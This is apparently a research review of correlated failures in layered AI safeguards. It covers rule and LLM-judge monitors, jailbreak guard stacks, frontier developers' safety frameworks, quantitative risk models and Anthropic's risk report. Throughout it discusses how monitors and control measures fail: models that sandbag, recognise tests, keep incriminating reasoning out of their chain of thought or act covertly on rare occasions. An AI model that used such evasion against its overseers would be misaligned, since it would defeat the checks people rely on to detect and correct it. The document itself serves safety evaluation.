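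The rule list also came from the same project as the three sets of actions. On 558 risky scripts from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the misses of the rules and the judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. Pairs of judges still overlapped more.

Individual miss rates were less stable than the gap between rule pairs and judge pairs. Yang's third Claude judge, Sonnet 5, missed 95 dangerous actions, whereas the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 safe actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. When Yang repeated the experiment with fixed versions of all three Claude judges, the rule pairs again scored well above the judge pairs.

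Fixing the version mattered because the provider didn't always supply the model Yang requested. An older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 batches, and in 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call showed the substitution. The older version judged 79% of the dangerous actions in one of the three sets and 32% in another. A developer without such a log could attribute a change in joint failures to a safeguard without realizing that it had tested two different models.

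### A more accurate layer that added nothing

Yang shows that a safeguard's own miss rate, which developers usually use to judge it, is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. The three Claude judges all missed the same 26 dangerous actions. The rules caught 22 of those, even though they missed more actions overall than Opus or Haiku did.

Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule list's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. The new rules caught 19 dangerous actions that the old ones had missed, but every group of three judges had already stopped all 19, so the stack was no safer than before. The crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions, but it did catch 2 of the 26.

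This result shows that an improvement adds protection only if it catches cases that the rest of the stack misses. A developer can check this before committing to a new layer by testing it on the actions that the current stack lets through. The result comes from one set of extra rules, so it doesn't show that better rules are generally useless.

Independence alone isn't enough either. The main rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in the set they weren't designed for, which mostly involved cloud services and software infrastructure. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of the dangerous actions the other layer misses, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

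### Sending an action to a human

Yang's judges could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a human for review. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the other layers each sent between 2 and 17. The experiment had no human reviewer, so Yang had to decide whether those 47 counted as caught.

If they do, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was by far the most accurate judge. If they don't, it missed 9.8%, slightly less than Opus's 10.9%.

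Counting referrals to a human as misses also reduces GPT-5.5's apparent contribution to the stack and removes most of the case for choosing it over the rules. GPT-5.5 caught 21 of the 26 actions that the Claude judges all missed, nearly as many as the rules, but it blocked only 13 of those and referred the other 8 to a human. When referrals count as misses throughout, the number of actions that the Claude judges all missed rises to 32, of which GPT-5.5 caught 13 and the rules caught 28.

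Five of Yang's conclusions changed in this way, and each time the lenient count favoured the judge that referred most often. The lenient count is right if human reviewers read every referral in time and always stop a dangerous action, while the strict count is right if they never stop one. A developer with human reviewers is probably somewhere in between, so it needs to measure how often they stop the dangerous actions referred to them.

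### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism

Two safeguards may fail together because they work in the same way, or because some cases are hard for any safeguard. Knowing which would help a developer choose another layer. A layer that works differently should help if the failures come from a shared mechanism, but it may also miss the cases that are hard for any safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the difficulty of a behaviour by how often the adversary obtained it from the unprotected model. After they allowed for difficulty, the average phi among the 15 pairs without the guard model fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the association. The share was 48% with the second adversary and 34% on Llama 2.

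The remaining 29% is not evidence of a shared mechanism, because the phi values were never clearly above the baseline. The two probes were the most likely pair to share a mechanism, since they read the same model and were trained on the same data, and they had the highest phi, at 0.646. But neither blocked any of the adversary's prompts on Vicuna, so the adversary did not have to overcome any shared way of detecting harm.

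Yang measured the difficulty of each action by how many of the other layers missed it. When Yang counted only the other two judges, difficulty explained 54% of the extra joint misses between a pair of judges. When Yang also counted the rules, the share fell to 32%. Treating referrals to a human as misses raised the two shares to 62% and 48%. Yang concludes that the data don't determine what share of the extra joint misses difficulty explains.

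The drop still shows that different actions are hard for the rules and for the judges. Difficulty depends on both the action and the method, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. If an action is hard for every language model but a simple rule catches it, it counts as "hard" by the judges' measure, but the cause may be a weakness that language models share. Using other language models to measure difficulty will therefore count some of the effect of a shared mechanism as difficulty.

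Measuring difficulty with a very different group of models can cause the opposite problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* used weaker open-weight judges to measure difficulty. Adjusting for this measure left the average correlation between frontier judges' errors at 0.47 on one dataset and lowered it only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. The frontier judges' errors may share a cause other than difficulty, or the cases that are hard for frontier judges may differ from those that are hard for weaker models.

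Some evidence suggests that changing the method helps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a collection of jailbreak attempts, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, even though all had learned from similar data. Yang's finding of low overlap between rules and judges also suggests this, but it compares only two kinds of method.

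Experiments that change one thing at a time could better separate the explanations. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest keeping the safeguards fixed while changing the underlying model. If safeguards fail together because they all depend on that model, training it to refuse more robustly should make their failures less correlated. For Yang's judges, an equivalent experiment would add checkers that are neither pattern-matching rules nor general-purpose language models and test whether they miss the same actions.

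### What the two studies can claim

The two experiments have nearly opposite strengths. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against an adversary, so their results are relevant to deliberate misuse. However, they protected small, three-year-old models, most of their safeguards did nothing against the adversary, and they tested only single prompts rather than long conversations. Their percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a frontier developer's stack. Their baseline is more widely useful, because anyone who attacks two safeguards separately will find some overlap that the safeguards didn't cause.

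Yang tested recent commercial models of the kind developers might use as judges. But people or language models wrote the actions in advance, and nobody adapted them to get past the safeguards. The near-independence of rules and judges therefore applies only to that set of actions. An attacker would concentrate on whatever both layers miss, and Yang warns against treating a score near 2 as protection against an attacker.

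Both methods also become less informative as safeguards improve, because they rely on counting failures. All five of Yang's layers missed the same dangerous action in only 2 of 560 cases. On Llama 2, Alotaibi and Ahmed's adversary got nothing past the seven-layer stack in 300 attempts. Even if those attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 1%, and a determined attacker can make far more than 300 attempts.

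## What published policies and numerical risk models do

A developer that has tested its model and its safeguards still needs a way to combine the results. At most frontier companies, people make a qualitative judgement under a published policy. A few researchers have built numerical models that use the same kinds of evidence to estimate a probability of harm or an annual cost.

### OpenAI's two reports

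OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure the company used to judge its GPT-6 models. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI runs automated tests on any model that might plausibly reach a danger threshold. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee appointed by OpenAI's leadership, then decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that it needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials.

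For a model that has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could occur, match each one to safeguards, describe how well those safeguards work, and assess the residual risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the company's board can reverse.

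The group judges the safeguards against the level of capability in the Capabilities Report, so a mistake about that level also affects the safeguards assessment. The mistake may even mean that nobody writes a Safeguards Report, because the group can recommend no further action if the automated test results stay below their thresholds. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model cleared this way has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Safeguards built for a dangerous model would fail 5% of the time, but the ordinary safeguards it gets would fail 40% of the time. The residual risk is then 4%, rather than the 0.5% it would be with the stronger safeguards. The real gap may be smaller, since OpenAI reuses many safeguards from one release to the next, and a misjudged model may inherit strong ones.

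OpenAI reduces the problem by treating its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, adds that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. If such caution cut the chance of missing a dangerous model from 10% to 2%, the residual risk in the example would fall to 0.8%, even though the safeguards would still fail 40% of the time on a model that the tests missed.

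### Separate tests for each safeguard

Since 2025, OpenAI has chosen how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. Before that, the company repeated its capability tests on the model with the safeguards on, a method it now calls flawed. The change was probably an improvement, because capability questions are not attacks, and a safeguard can block all of them but still fail against someone trying to get past it. But the old method tested the safeguards together, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for six layers show how far separate tests can mislead.

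OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* links the new Safeguards Reports to defence in depth. How much protection defence in depth provides depends on how much the layers' failures overlap, and the framework has no rule for estimating that overlap. Instead, OpenAI says it can address each known route to misuse through one or more of three claims: the model reliably refuses to help, monitors catch misuse before it does too much harm, or the people with access won't misuse the model.

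OpenAI's claim about monitors applies only "if a model does not refuse", but the evidence OpenAI suggests for it is less specific. That evidence includes red-teaming (having testers play the attacker) of each monitoring mechanism and the time staff take to fix known jailbreaks. Neither shows how often the monitors catch requests that got past the refusal training, unless the testers deliberately choose those requests.

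OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement in one safeguard, but its effect on the safeguards combined depends on how many of the newly refused requests the classifiers would have stopped anyway, which these figures don't measure.

### Where OpenAI comes close to naming a common cause

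Some passages in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deal with dependence, although OpenAI doesn't use the word. In the clearest, on cybersecurity, OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills that could also work for long periods without direction might bypass monitoring or a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach). It could then compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". Reliability engineers would call this a common cause, because a single ability could disable safeguards against biological misuse as well as those against hacking.

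OpenAI also has rules for two abilities that it studies but has not yet set thresholds for. If a model sandbags, testers should find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's capabilities. If a model with High or Critical capabilities can undermine its safeguards, or tends to, the argument for those safeguards has to hold up against "the discovered capability and/or propensity".

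The word "discovered" limits this protection. A model that hid the ability during testing would trigger neither rule. The capability assessment and the safeguards are most likely to fail together in this case. The cautious upper bound would help more if OpenAI applied it whenever it could not rule out sandbagging.

Capability tests can also serve as evidence about safeguards. To argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, OpenAI may claim that the model can't carry out a severely harmful task by itself. The evidence comes from tests of how well the model works on long tasks without direction. If the model sandbagged on those tests, the capability report and the safeguard report would both be wrong for the same reason. Treating the two reports as independent evidence of safety would therefore count the same tests twice.

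OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines some levels of capability by the safeguards that a model can defeat. It has three tiers for loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. A model at the middle tier does the work of an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection by several kinds of evaluation, including monitoring of its chain of thought. At the top tier, monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that the model is evading human control. Placing a model on this scale therefore requires judging its monitors as well as the model. OpenAI describes most of this scale as exploratory.

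The company also promises to record foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. A shared cause of failure would be an obvious one to record. But neither the Preparedness Framework nor the newer framework's rules on accepting residual risk call for the Safety Advisory Group to estimate how often the safeguards would fail if the capability assessment were wrong.

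OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which GPT-6 Astra operates tools. The monitors check both the model's reasoning and its actions, but OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The extended monitoring therefore relies in part on evidence that has become less informative, although it may still catch a harmful action when the reasoning looks innocent.

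OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning in unrelated text, which it takes to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also concluded that it needs ways to audit models besides reading their chains of thought. This is a sensible response to a common cause of failure, because a method that doesn't depend on the written reasoning could still work if that reasoning became misleading.

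### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to pair each capability threshold with a required standard of protection. In May 2025 the company applied its AI Safety Level 3 standard to Claude Opus 4 and published a report on the safeguards, which were aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but had not established that it had. The safeguards included classifiers that screened exchanges in real time, monitoring for successful jailbreaks, and a process for fixing them quickly.

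The policy also called for a series of layers, each designed to catch attempts that got past the earlier ones. This is close to what Littlewood and Strigini call tailoring, and it is the right aim because it focuses on the conditional probability. But designing a layer for this purpose doesn't show that it succeeds.

Tying safeguards to capability thresholds can make failures less dependent when the capability assessment is right, because a model that is harder to safeguard also gets stronger safeguards. A model whose capabilities the developer underestimates does not get those stronger safeguards.

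In 2026, with version 3 of the policy, Anthropic moved to Risk Reports, in which it considers its models together and weighs capabilities, threats and safeguards in a single document. The August 2026 report has this form. Unlike a table of thresholds, such a report can include an argument about what several protections share.

Google DeepMind also ties safeguards to thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it defined two levels for a model's ability to understand its situation and act stealthily. At the lower level, the company could not rule out that the model would undermine human control without further safeguards. It proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as one such safeguard. At the higher level, it could not rule this out even with that monitoring, and it described the further measures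 needed as a matter for research.

DeepMind is unusually direct about this dependence, naming a safeguard and the level of capability that would defeat it. But testers still have to recognise when a model reaches that level, and a model stealthy enough to defeat the monitor might also be able to hide this ability from them.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities, for later improvements in those abilities, and for people or models getting round the safeguards. A developer could make a separate allowance for each of these, but even if each was generous by itself, a model that was good at concealment could use up several at once. A margin that covers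 the combination has to be larger than one that covers only the worst single failure.

### Whether the policies show that risk is low enough

A policy that pairs thresholds with safeguards implies that a model at a given level of capability, with the safeguards for that level, poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated company policies partly on whether the companies had shown this. The raters looked for a stated risk tolerance and for reasons to believe that each pair of thresholds would keep risk within it.

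They concluded that the basic inputs to risk management were underdeveloped across the industry. Companies also kept discretion at key decision points, and most had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Some had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. As a result, outsiders had little basis for judging whether current practices were adequate.

Asking a developer to justify each pair is useful because the developer has to consider how well the safeguards work at that level of capability. But a developer could justify every pair and still put a model in the wrong one, so the tolerance has to cover the risk from misjudged models added to the risk from correctly judged ones.

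### A ransomware attack in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that company policies set thresholds for capability, which is only a source of risk, rather than for the risk itself. They propose estimating the risk in six steps, which they have tested most thoroughly on cyberattacks. The example below follows their steps with invented figures.

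1. **Choose a scenario.** Murray and colleagues combine a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their lists allow 560 combinations, which they narrow down by looking at past attacks, plausibility and the ways in which AI could help. Here, criminal gangs attack hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

2. **Break it into parts.** The analyst needs the number of gangs, the number of attempts that each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.

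3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** Suppose 20 gangs make 10 attempts each, or 200 in all. A gang can get in by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. At least one works in 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%, of attempts. Once inside, the gang manages to lock the files 25% of the time, so 11% of attempts succeed. That makes 22 successful attacks a year. At $2 million each, they cost $44 million.

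4. **Choose evidence about the AI model.** Murray and colleagues mainly use benchmarks whose tasks they can rank by difficulty, because these are cheap and easy to repeat.

5. **Estimate what AI adds.** Experts consider a model that can solve tasks up to a certain difficulty, and say how each part of the scenario would change if the gangs could use it. Suppose each gang now makes 15 attempts and exploits a software flaw successfully 50% of the time. The chance of getting in rises to 65% and the overall success rate to 16.25%. The gangs carry out about 49 successful attacks, which cost $97.5 million, so AI adds $53.5 million a year.

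6. **Combine the uncertainties.** The experts give ranges as well as best guesses. A computer draws a value for each part from its range, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. This is a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives a spread of possible damages, from which an analyst can read off the chance that the cost exceeds a chosen amount.

The results depend mostly on the experts' estimates, and Murray and colleagues report one small check on them. They gave a reviewer 12 probabilities with reasons, three of which they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it involved one person and showed only that an expert can spot planted errors. A single risk model can also take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues have tried using language models in place of experts.

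In step 5, the experts assume that the attacker has full access to the AI model, so their estimate is closer to a capability assessment than to a residual risk. Murray and colleagues suggest using it to work out how strong the safeguards must be to keep the risk below a threshold, and then comparing that with how well the safeguards perform. The developer still has to make sure that the measured performance applies to a model with the capability assumed in the estimate.

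### Drawing two inputs together

Murray and colleagues allow for dependence between parts of a scenario. Experts estimate each stage assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If a shared cause such as the attacker's skill affects several stages, the analyst can add it to the network as a variable that influences them all.

The simulation also preserves differences between experts by taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. Suppose one expert gives each of two stages a 10% chance of success and another gives each a 50% chance. Keeping their answers separate gives an average chance of 13% that both stages succeed. Averaging their estimates first, to get 30% for each stage, would give 9%.

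However, Murray and colleagues leave out some connections between quantities "for computational reasons". One they mention is between the number of attackers and the probability of success, although they would expect more people to attempt an attack if it were more likely to work.

The ransomware example shows the effect this omission can have. Suppose the experts are unsure whether the gangs will make 100 or 500 attempts in a year, and whether 5% or 27.5% of attempts will succeed. If the two values in each pair are equally likely, the averages are still 300 attempts and 16.25%. The table compares drawing the number of attempts and the success rate separately with always drawing both high or both low.

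| | Drawn separately | Drawn together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successful attacks | 49 | 71 |
| Average annual damage | $97.5 million | $142.5 million |
| Chance that damage exceeds $200 million | 25% | 50% |

The average damage is 46% higher and a very costly year is twice as likely, even though the experts' answers about the individual quantities are unchanged. The increase in average damage comes from the covariance in the earlier formula, here between two uncertain quantities instead of two yes-or-no events. Always drawing both quantities high or both low is an extreme assumption. With a correlation of 0.5, the average damage would be $120 million.

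Dependence can also make the calculated risk too high, because overlapping failures hurt whichever side relies on having alternatives, and here that is the attacker. The gangs have two ways into a hospital, and the 65% chance of getting in assumes that the two fail independently. If hospitals that train their staff well also fix software flaws promptly, both methods will tend to fail at the same places. In the extreme case, tricking an employee works only where exploiting a flaw would also work, and the chance of getting in is 50%.

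### When the capability tests are wrong

For a release decision, the most important missing connection is between the capability tests and everything calculated from them. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on accurate evaluations. If testers failed to bring out a model's full ability, because they made too little effort or the model sandbagged, every estimate based on those tests would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect the probability of such a failure to outweigh every other parameter once analysts include it.

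Suppose an attack has three stages, the last of which is getting past the developer's safeguards. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the tests missed much of the model's ability. Each stage succeeds 60% of the time if they did, and 20% of the time if they measured the model correctly.

The tests are either right or wrong about the model, so the probabilities for all three stages change together. The correct figure is therefore (0.9 × 0.2³) + (0.1 × 0.6³), or 2.9%. Three-quarters of this risk comes from the one case in ten in which the tests were wrong. An analyst who takes the tests at face value gets only 0.2³, or 0.8%. One who allows for error in each stage separately uses the average of 24% and gets 0.24³, or about 1.4%.

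The second analyst's mistake is easy to miss because the margin for error at each stage is the right size. A developer might make the same mistake if one team allowed for under-elicitation in its capability estimate and another allowed for it in a separate safeguard test.

The same error would also affect several scenarios at once. If tests understate a model's hacking ability, the estimates for attacks on hospitals, banks and power companies will all be too low. The average damages from these scenarios can still be added together, even if the scenarios are correlated, provided that each average already allows for the error. But correlation changes the chance of an exceptionally bad year, because large losses would tend to occur together. A company or regulator with a limit on catastrophic losses should therefore sample the scenarios jointly too.

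### Looking for interactions before estimating them

An analyst can include a connection only after noticing it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on finding connections. It adapts methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries into a workbook that takes assessors through a long list of hazards. Assessors consider what a model can do, what it knows, what it has access to and whom it could affect.

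After examining these features separately, assessors can examine them in pairs, asking whether two features together would open a route to harm that neither would open alone, increase an existing risk, or change its nature. There are too many combinations of three or more to check them all, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend starting from threats that people have already identified or can imagine. In one of their examples, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together make possible an attack that no two of them would make possible.

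Assessors then trace how harm might spread. The workbook's list of mechanisms for this includes correlation. For instance, if many healthcare providers adopt similar diagnostic models, the same group of patients may be at a disadvantage with every provider. Where several routes to harm depend on one another, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network.

For the final estimate, they multiply conditional probabilities. As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the formula is

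P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused).

Multiplying is correct here even if the events are dependent, as long as an assessor who accounts for safeguards in the last two terms uses the safeguards' failure rate on a model that has the capability.

Wisakanto and colleagues ask for probabilities in broad bands because nobody has the data for exact figures. This avoids false precision but can hide moderate dependence between failures. If a band covers a factor of ten, the sixfold error in the earlier example, from 0.5% to 3%, might not move the estimate into another band, but an error as large as the one for ten supposedly independent layers would.

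The analysis of interactions is also optional, because the workbook's quicker levels of assessment cover broad groups of features without these second-order effects. An organisation with little time would therefore skip the part that deals most directly with joint failure. At every level, though, Wisakanto and colleagues require assessors to record their key assumptions and how much the result would change if a critical one were wrong. An assessor could use that record to state that the safeguard estimate relies on the capability estimate.

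### From the effort of evasion to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low. The group that wrote it included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

The developer first pays red-teamers to get harmful help from the assistant with its safeguards on, and measures how much effort this takes. It then enters the result into a model of how people behave. Experts estimate how many people would attempt to cause the harm, how much effort they would be willing to make, and how their chance of success would rise with effort, both with and without the assistant. Safeguards reduce the risk by making the assistant's help harder to obtain, so some people give up and others run out of time. The developer can repeat the calculation after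 release, so a new jailbreak that makes evasion easier immediately raises the estimated risk.

This approach avoids one of the problems with OpenAI's separate efficacy tests. The red-teamers attack all the safeguards together, so their results already include any overlap between the layers' failures, at least for the attack methods they think of. Nobody has to multiply the refusal training's failure rate by the classifier's.

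The link with capability remains, because the developer separately estimates how much the assistant would help someone who got past the safeguards. That estimate will be too low if the developer underrates the assistant. The measured effort may also be too high if the red-teamers knew less than real attackers about how to use the model's abilities.

Differences in attackers' skill can also make the inputs correlated, because someone with the patience and technical skill to get past the safeguards may be better at carrying out the rest of the plan. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of would-be attackers are unskilled. They get past the safeguards 2% of the time, and with the assistant's help they would then succeed 1% of the time. For the other 10%, who are skilled, the rates are 40% and 20%. On average, attackers get past the safeguards 5.8% of the time and would succeed 2.9%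 of the time if they all had the assistant's help. Multiplying these averages gives a 0.17% chance that an attempt causes harm. Calculating the risk for each group before averaging gives 0.82%, nearly five times as much, and almost all of it comes from the skilled attackers. A developer using this method should therefore record how much effort evasion takes for red-teamers at each skill level, and combine that with the estimate of success for attackers at the same level before averaging.

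## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: many claims resting on one

Anthropic's 186-page risk report of 14 August 2026 includes much more of the reasoning behind its verdict than developers usually publish. Its misalignment section splits the argument into numbered claims, so a reader can work out which conclusions would fail together.

The section covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company uses both heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic is concerned that a misaligned model with that much access could make a later catastrophe more likely. It lists eight ways this might happen, including holding back effort on safety research, planting flaws in code or training data that would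 help a future misaligned model, escaping the company's control, and undermining decisions at other AI companies or in governments.

### Three kinds of misalignment

Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm it should expect from misaligned behaviour after its mitigations have done their work. It deals separately with harm by routes outside the eight and with misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose. It divides the rest into three kinds:

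- **Known misalignment** is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists.
- **Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment** would affect a model's behaviour across a broad range of situations.
- **Unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment** would appear only under narrower conditions, which testing could plausibly miss.

The risk from each kind is a product of three factors, and the total is the sum of the three products:

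risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm not mitigated

The reassurance comes from different factors for different kinds of misalignment. Anthropic has observed known misalignment, so it argues that this kind does little harm and is likely to be mitigated. For pervasive misalignment, nearly all the reassurance comes from Anthropic's view that it is very unlikely to exist. If it does exist, Anthropic thinks mitigation is only "somewhat likely". For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that mitigation is likely, but is less confident about the harm.

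In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of the document, Mowshowitz calls this decomposition an accounting identity. It is true by definition, but nobody can currently measure its terms well, which limits its usefulness. It still makes clear what each argument has to establish, including the conditions under which each factor has to hold.

### What the third factor has to assume

The product is exact if each factor is conditional on the one before, as with the probabilities that Wisakanto and colleagues multiply. The third factor must therefore be the fraction of harm that would go unmitigated *in cases where the misalignment exists and does harm*, and the model in those cases is probably not typical.

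Strong covert capabilities don't make a model more likely to be misaligned, but they make any misalignment more likely to stay unknown and the resulting harm harder to stop. The same hidden fact therefore raises both the first and third factors.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it has them, the chance of undetected pervasive misalignment is 10%, and 90% of the harm would go unmitigated. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.5% and 20%. Suppose the potential harm is the same in both cases.

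| Method | Chance of misalignment | Fraction unmitigated | Expected share of the potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that the model lacks covert capabilities | 0.5% | 20% | 0.10% |
| Average each factor separately | 1.45% | 27% | 0.39% |
| Make the third factor conditional on the first | 1.45% | 68% | 0.99% |

The last row is correct. The fraction rises from 27% to 68% because a model with undetected misalignment has a 69% chance of also having the covert capabilities. A developer estimating how well its mitigations would work against undetected misalignment should therefore give most weight to the case where the model has those capabilities.

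Mowshowitz makes the same objection without the arithmetic. He rejects the claim that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated, because a company is unlikely to have mitigated something it never noticed. Anthropic doesn't put much weight on the claim and relies more on such misalignment being unlikely, but that argument also assumes that Anthropic would have noticed it.

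### Claim 1 and the claims that need it

Anthropic's Claim 1 is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If this is true, a misaligned model couldn't reason, plan and act against its developer's wishes for long without leaving signs the developer would notice. Most of the later claims depend on Claim 1 in some form.

| Claim | How it relies on Claim 1 |
|---|---|
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Anthropic has seen models misbehave to complete a task, but has seen no sign of hidden aims |
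| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Anthropic found none in earlier, similarly trained models and believes it would have |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | The arguments are mostly weaker versions of those for Claim 3 |
| 5. Catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is likely to be mitigated | A model would need several attempts, and Anthropic expects to detect at least one |
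| 6. Catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated | Mitigation has to start with noticing the problem |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | For some of the eight routes, the case is partly that Anthropic would detect the attempt |
| 8. Risk from engineered misalignment is low | The misalignment would have to escape monitoring, though lack of motive is a separate argument |

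According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. He agrees, and adds that a strong and general version of Claim 1 would be valuable for the same reason, although even a model with no covert capability wouldn't fully reassure him.

The claims don't all depend on it equally. The argument that few people would have a motive to engineer a catastrophic flaw doesn't depend on what the model can hide. Anthropic's argument that a model is unlikely to start misbehaving in deployment if nothing similar appeared during training is partly a claim about how training works. One argument for Claim 4 is less independent than it looks. Anthropic judges that current models aren't yet capable enough to get everything right that such a harm would require, but its evidence is capability testing, which sandbagging could distort. Sandbagging could also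 distort the evidence for OpenAI's similar claim.

Claim 5 is the clearest example of how a shared assumption can undo an argument that looks strong. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would probably have to try many times, that many of those attempts would be monitored, that Anthropic would probably detect at least one, and that it could then act. Each step is correctly conditional on the one before, but the problem lies in the step from many attempts to at least one detection.

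Suppose monitors have a 5% chance of catching each attempt, again an invented figure. If detections are independent, the chance that they miss all of 100 attempts is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if there is a 10% chance that the model is good enough at concealment to cut the detection rate to 1 in 10,000, the chance of missing all 100 rises to about 10%. Over 1,000 attempts it is still 9%, because repetition makes it very unlikely that a model escapes detection by luck but does little to catch one that can hide its attempts.

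Mowshowitz doubts this argument for another reason, which is that Anthropic already detects and tolerates a good deal of minor misbehaviour. One detection would be enough only if dangerous misbehaviour looked different from the kind that staff are used to seeing.

### The evidence for Claim 1

Anthropic's main evidence comes from testing four abilities that a model would need in order to act covertly:

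- working through a problem without writing out the reasoning;
- keeping something out of its written reasoning that influenced what it did;
- disguising a harmful action as part of ordinary work;
- acting on an aim only on rare, well-chosen occasions.

The models did poorly on all of these tests. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but he finds the tests less convincing, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise that it was being tested for them and perform badly on purpose. Separate evidence about the models' internal activity reassures him somewhat. Anthropic's main doubts about the report include the possibility that it has misjudged covert capability.

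A training mistake weakens the evidence from models' written reasoning. If a model's reasoning is included in what gets scored for reward, training may teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, whether or not it reflects what the model is doing. Anthropic found that it had accidentally exposed reasoning in this way while training several models. It estimates that this happened in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.1% for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. More than once, Anthropic believed it had removed almost all such leaks and then found others.

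Anthropic believes the exposure substantially reduced the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, as measured by SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a hidden side task while being monitored. Anthropic saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. The mistake is a common cause in the engineering sense, because the monitors used while a model works and the tests of whether it is hiding something both read its reasoning.

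Evidence since August is also less reassuring. As mentioned earlier, Mythos 5.1 is skilled at controlling its reasoning and completing covert side tasks, which are the abilities Claim 1 is about. In its own tests of unreleased models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This doesn't show that Claim 1 was false in August, but it means a developer needs new evidence to make the same claim about each new model.

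### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test could spoil several assessments at once. It could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, behave well on an alignment test, and hide how easily it can get past a monitor. All three results would be reassuring but wrong for the same reason. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests could appear benign in evaluations and act differently after release, which would worsen many threats together.

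Test recognition also makes two of Anthropic's three categories harder to tell apart. Mowshowitz points out that the "context" in context-dependent misalignment could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. Misalignment that looks narrow to the testers could then be present throughout ordinary use.

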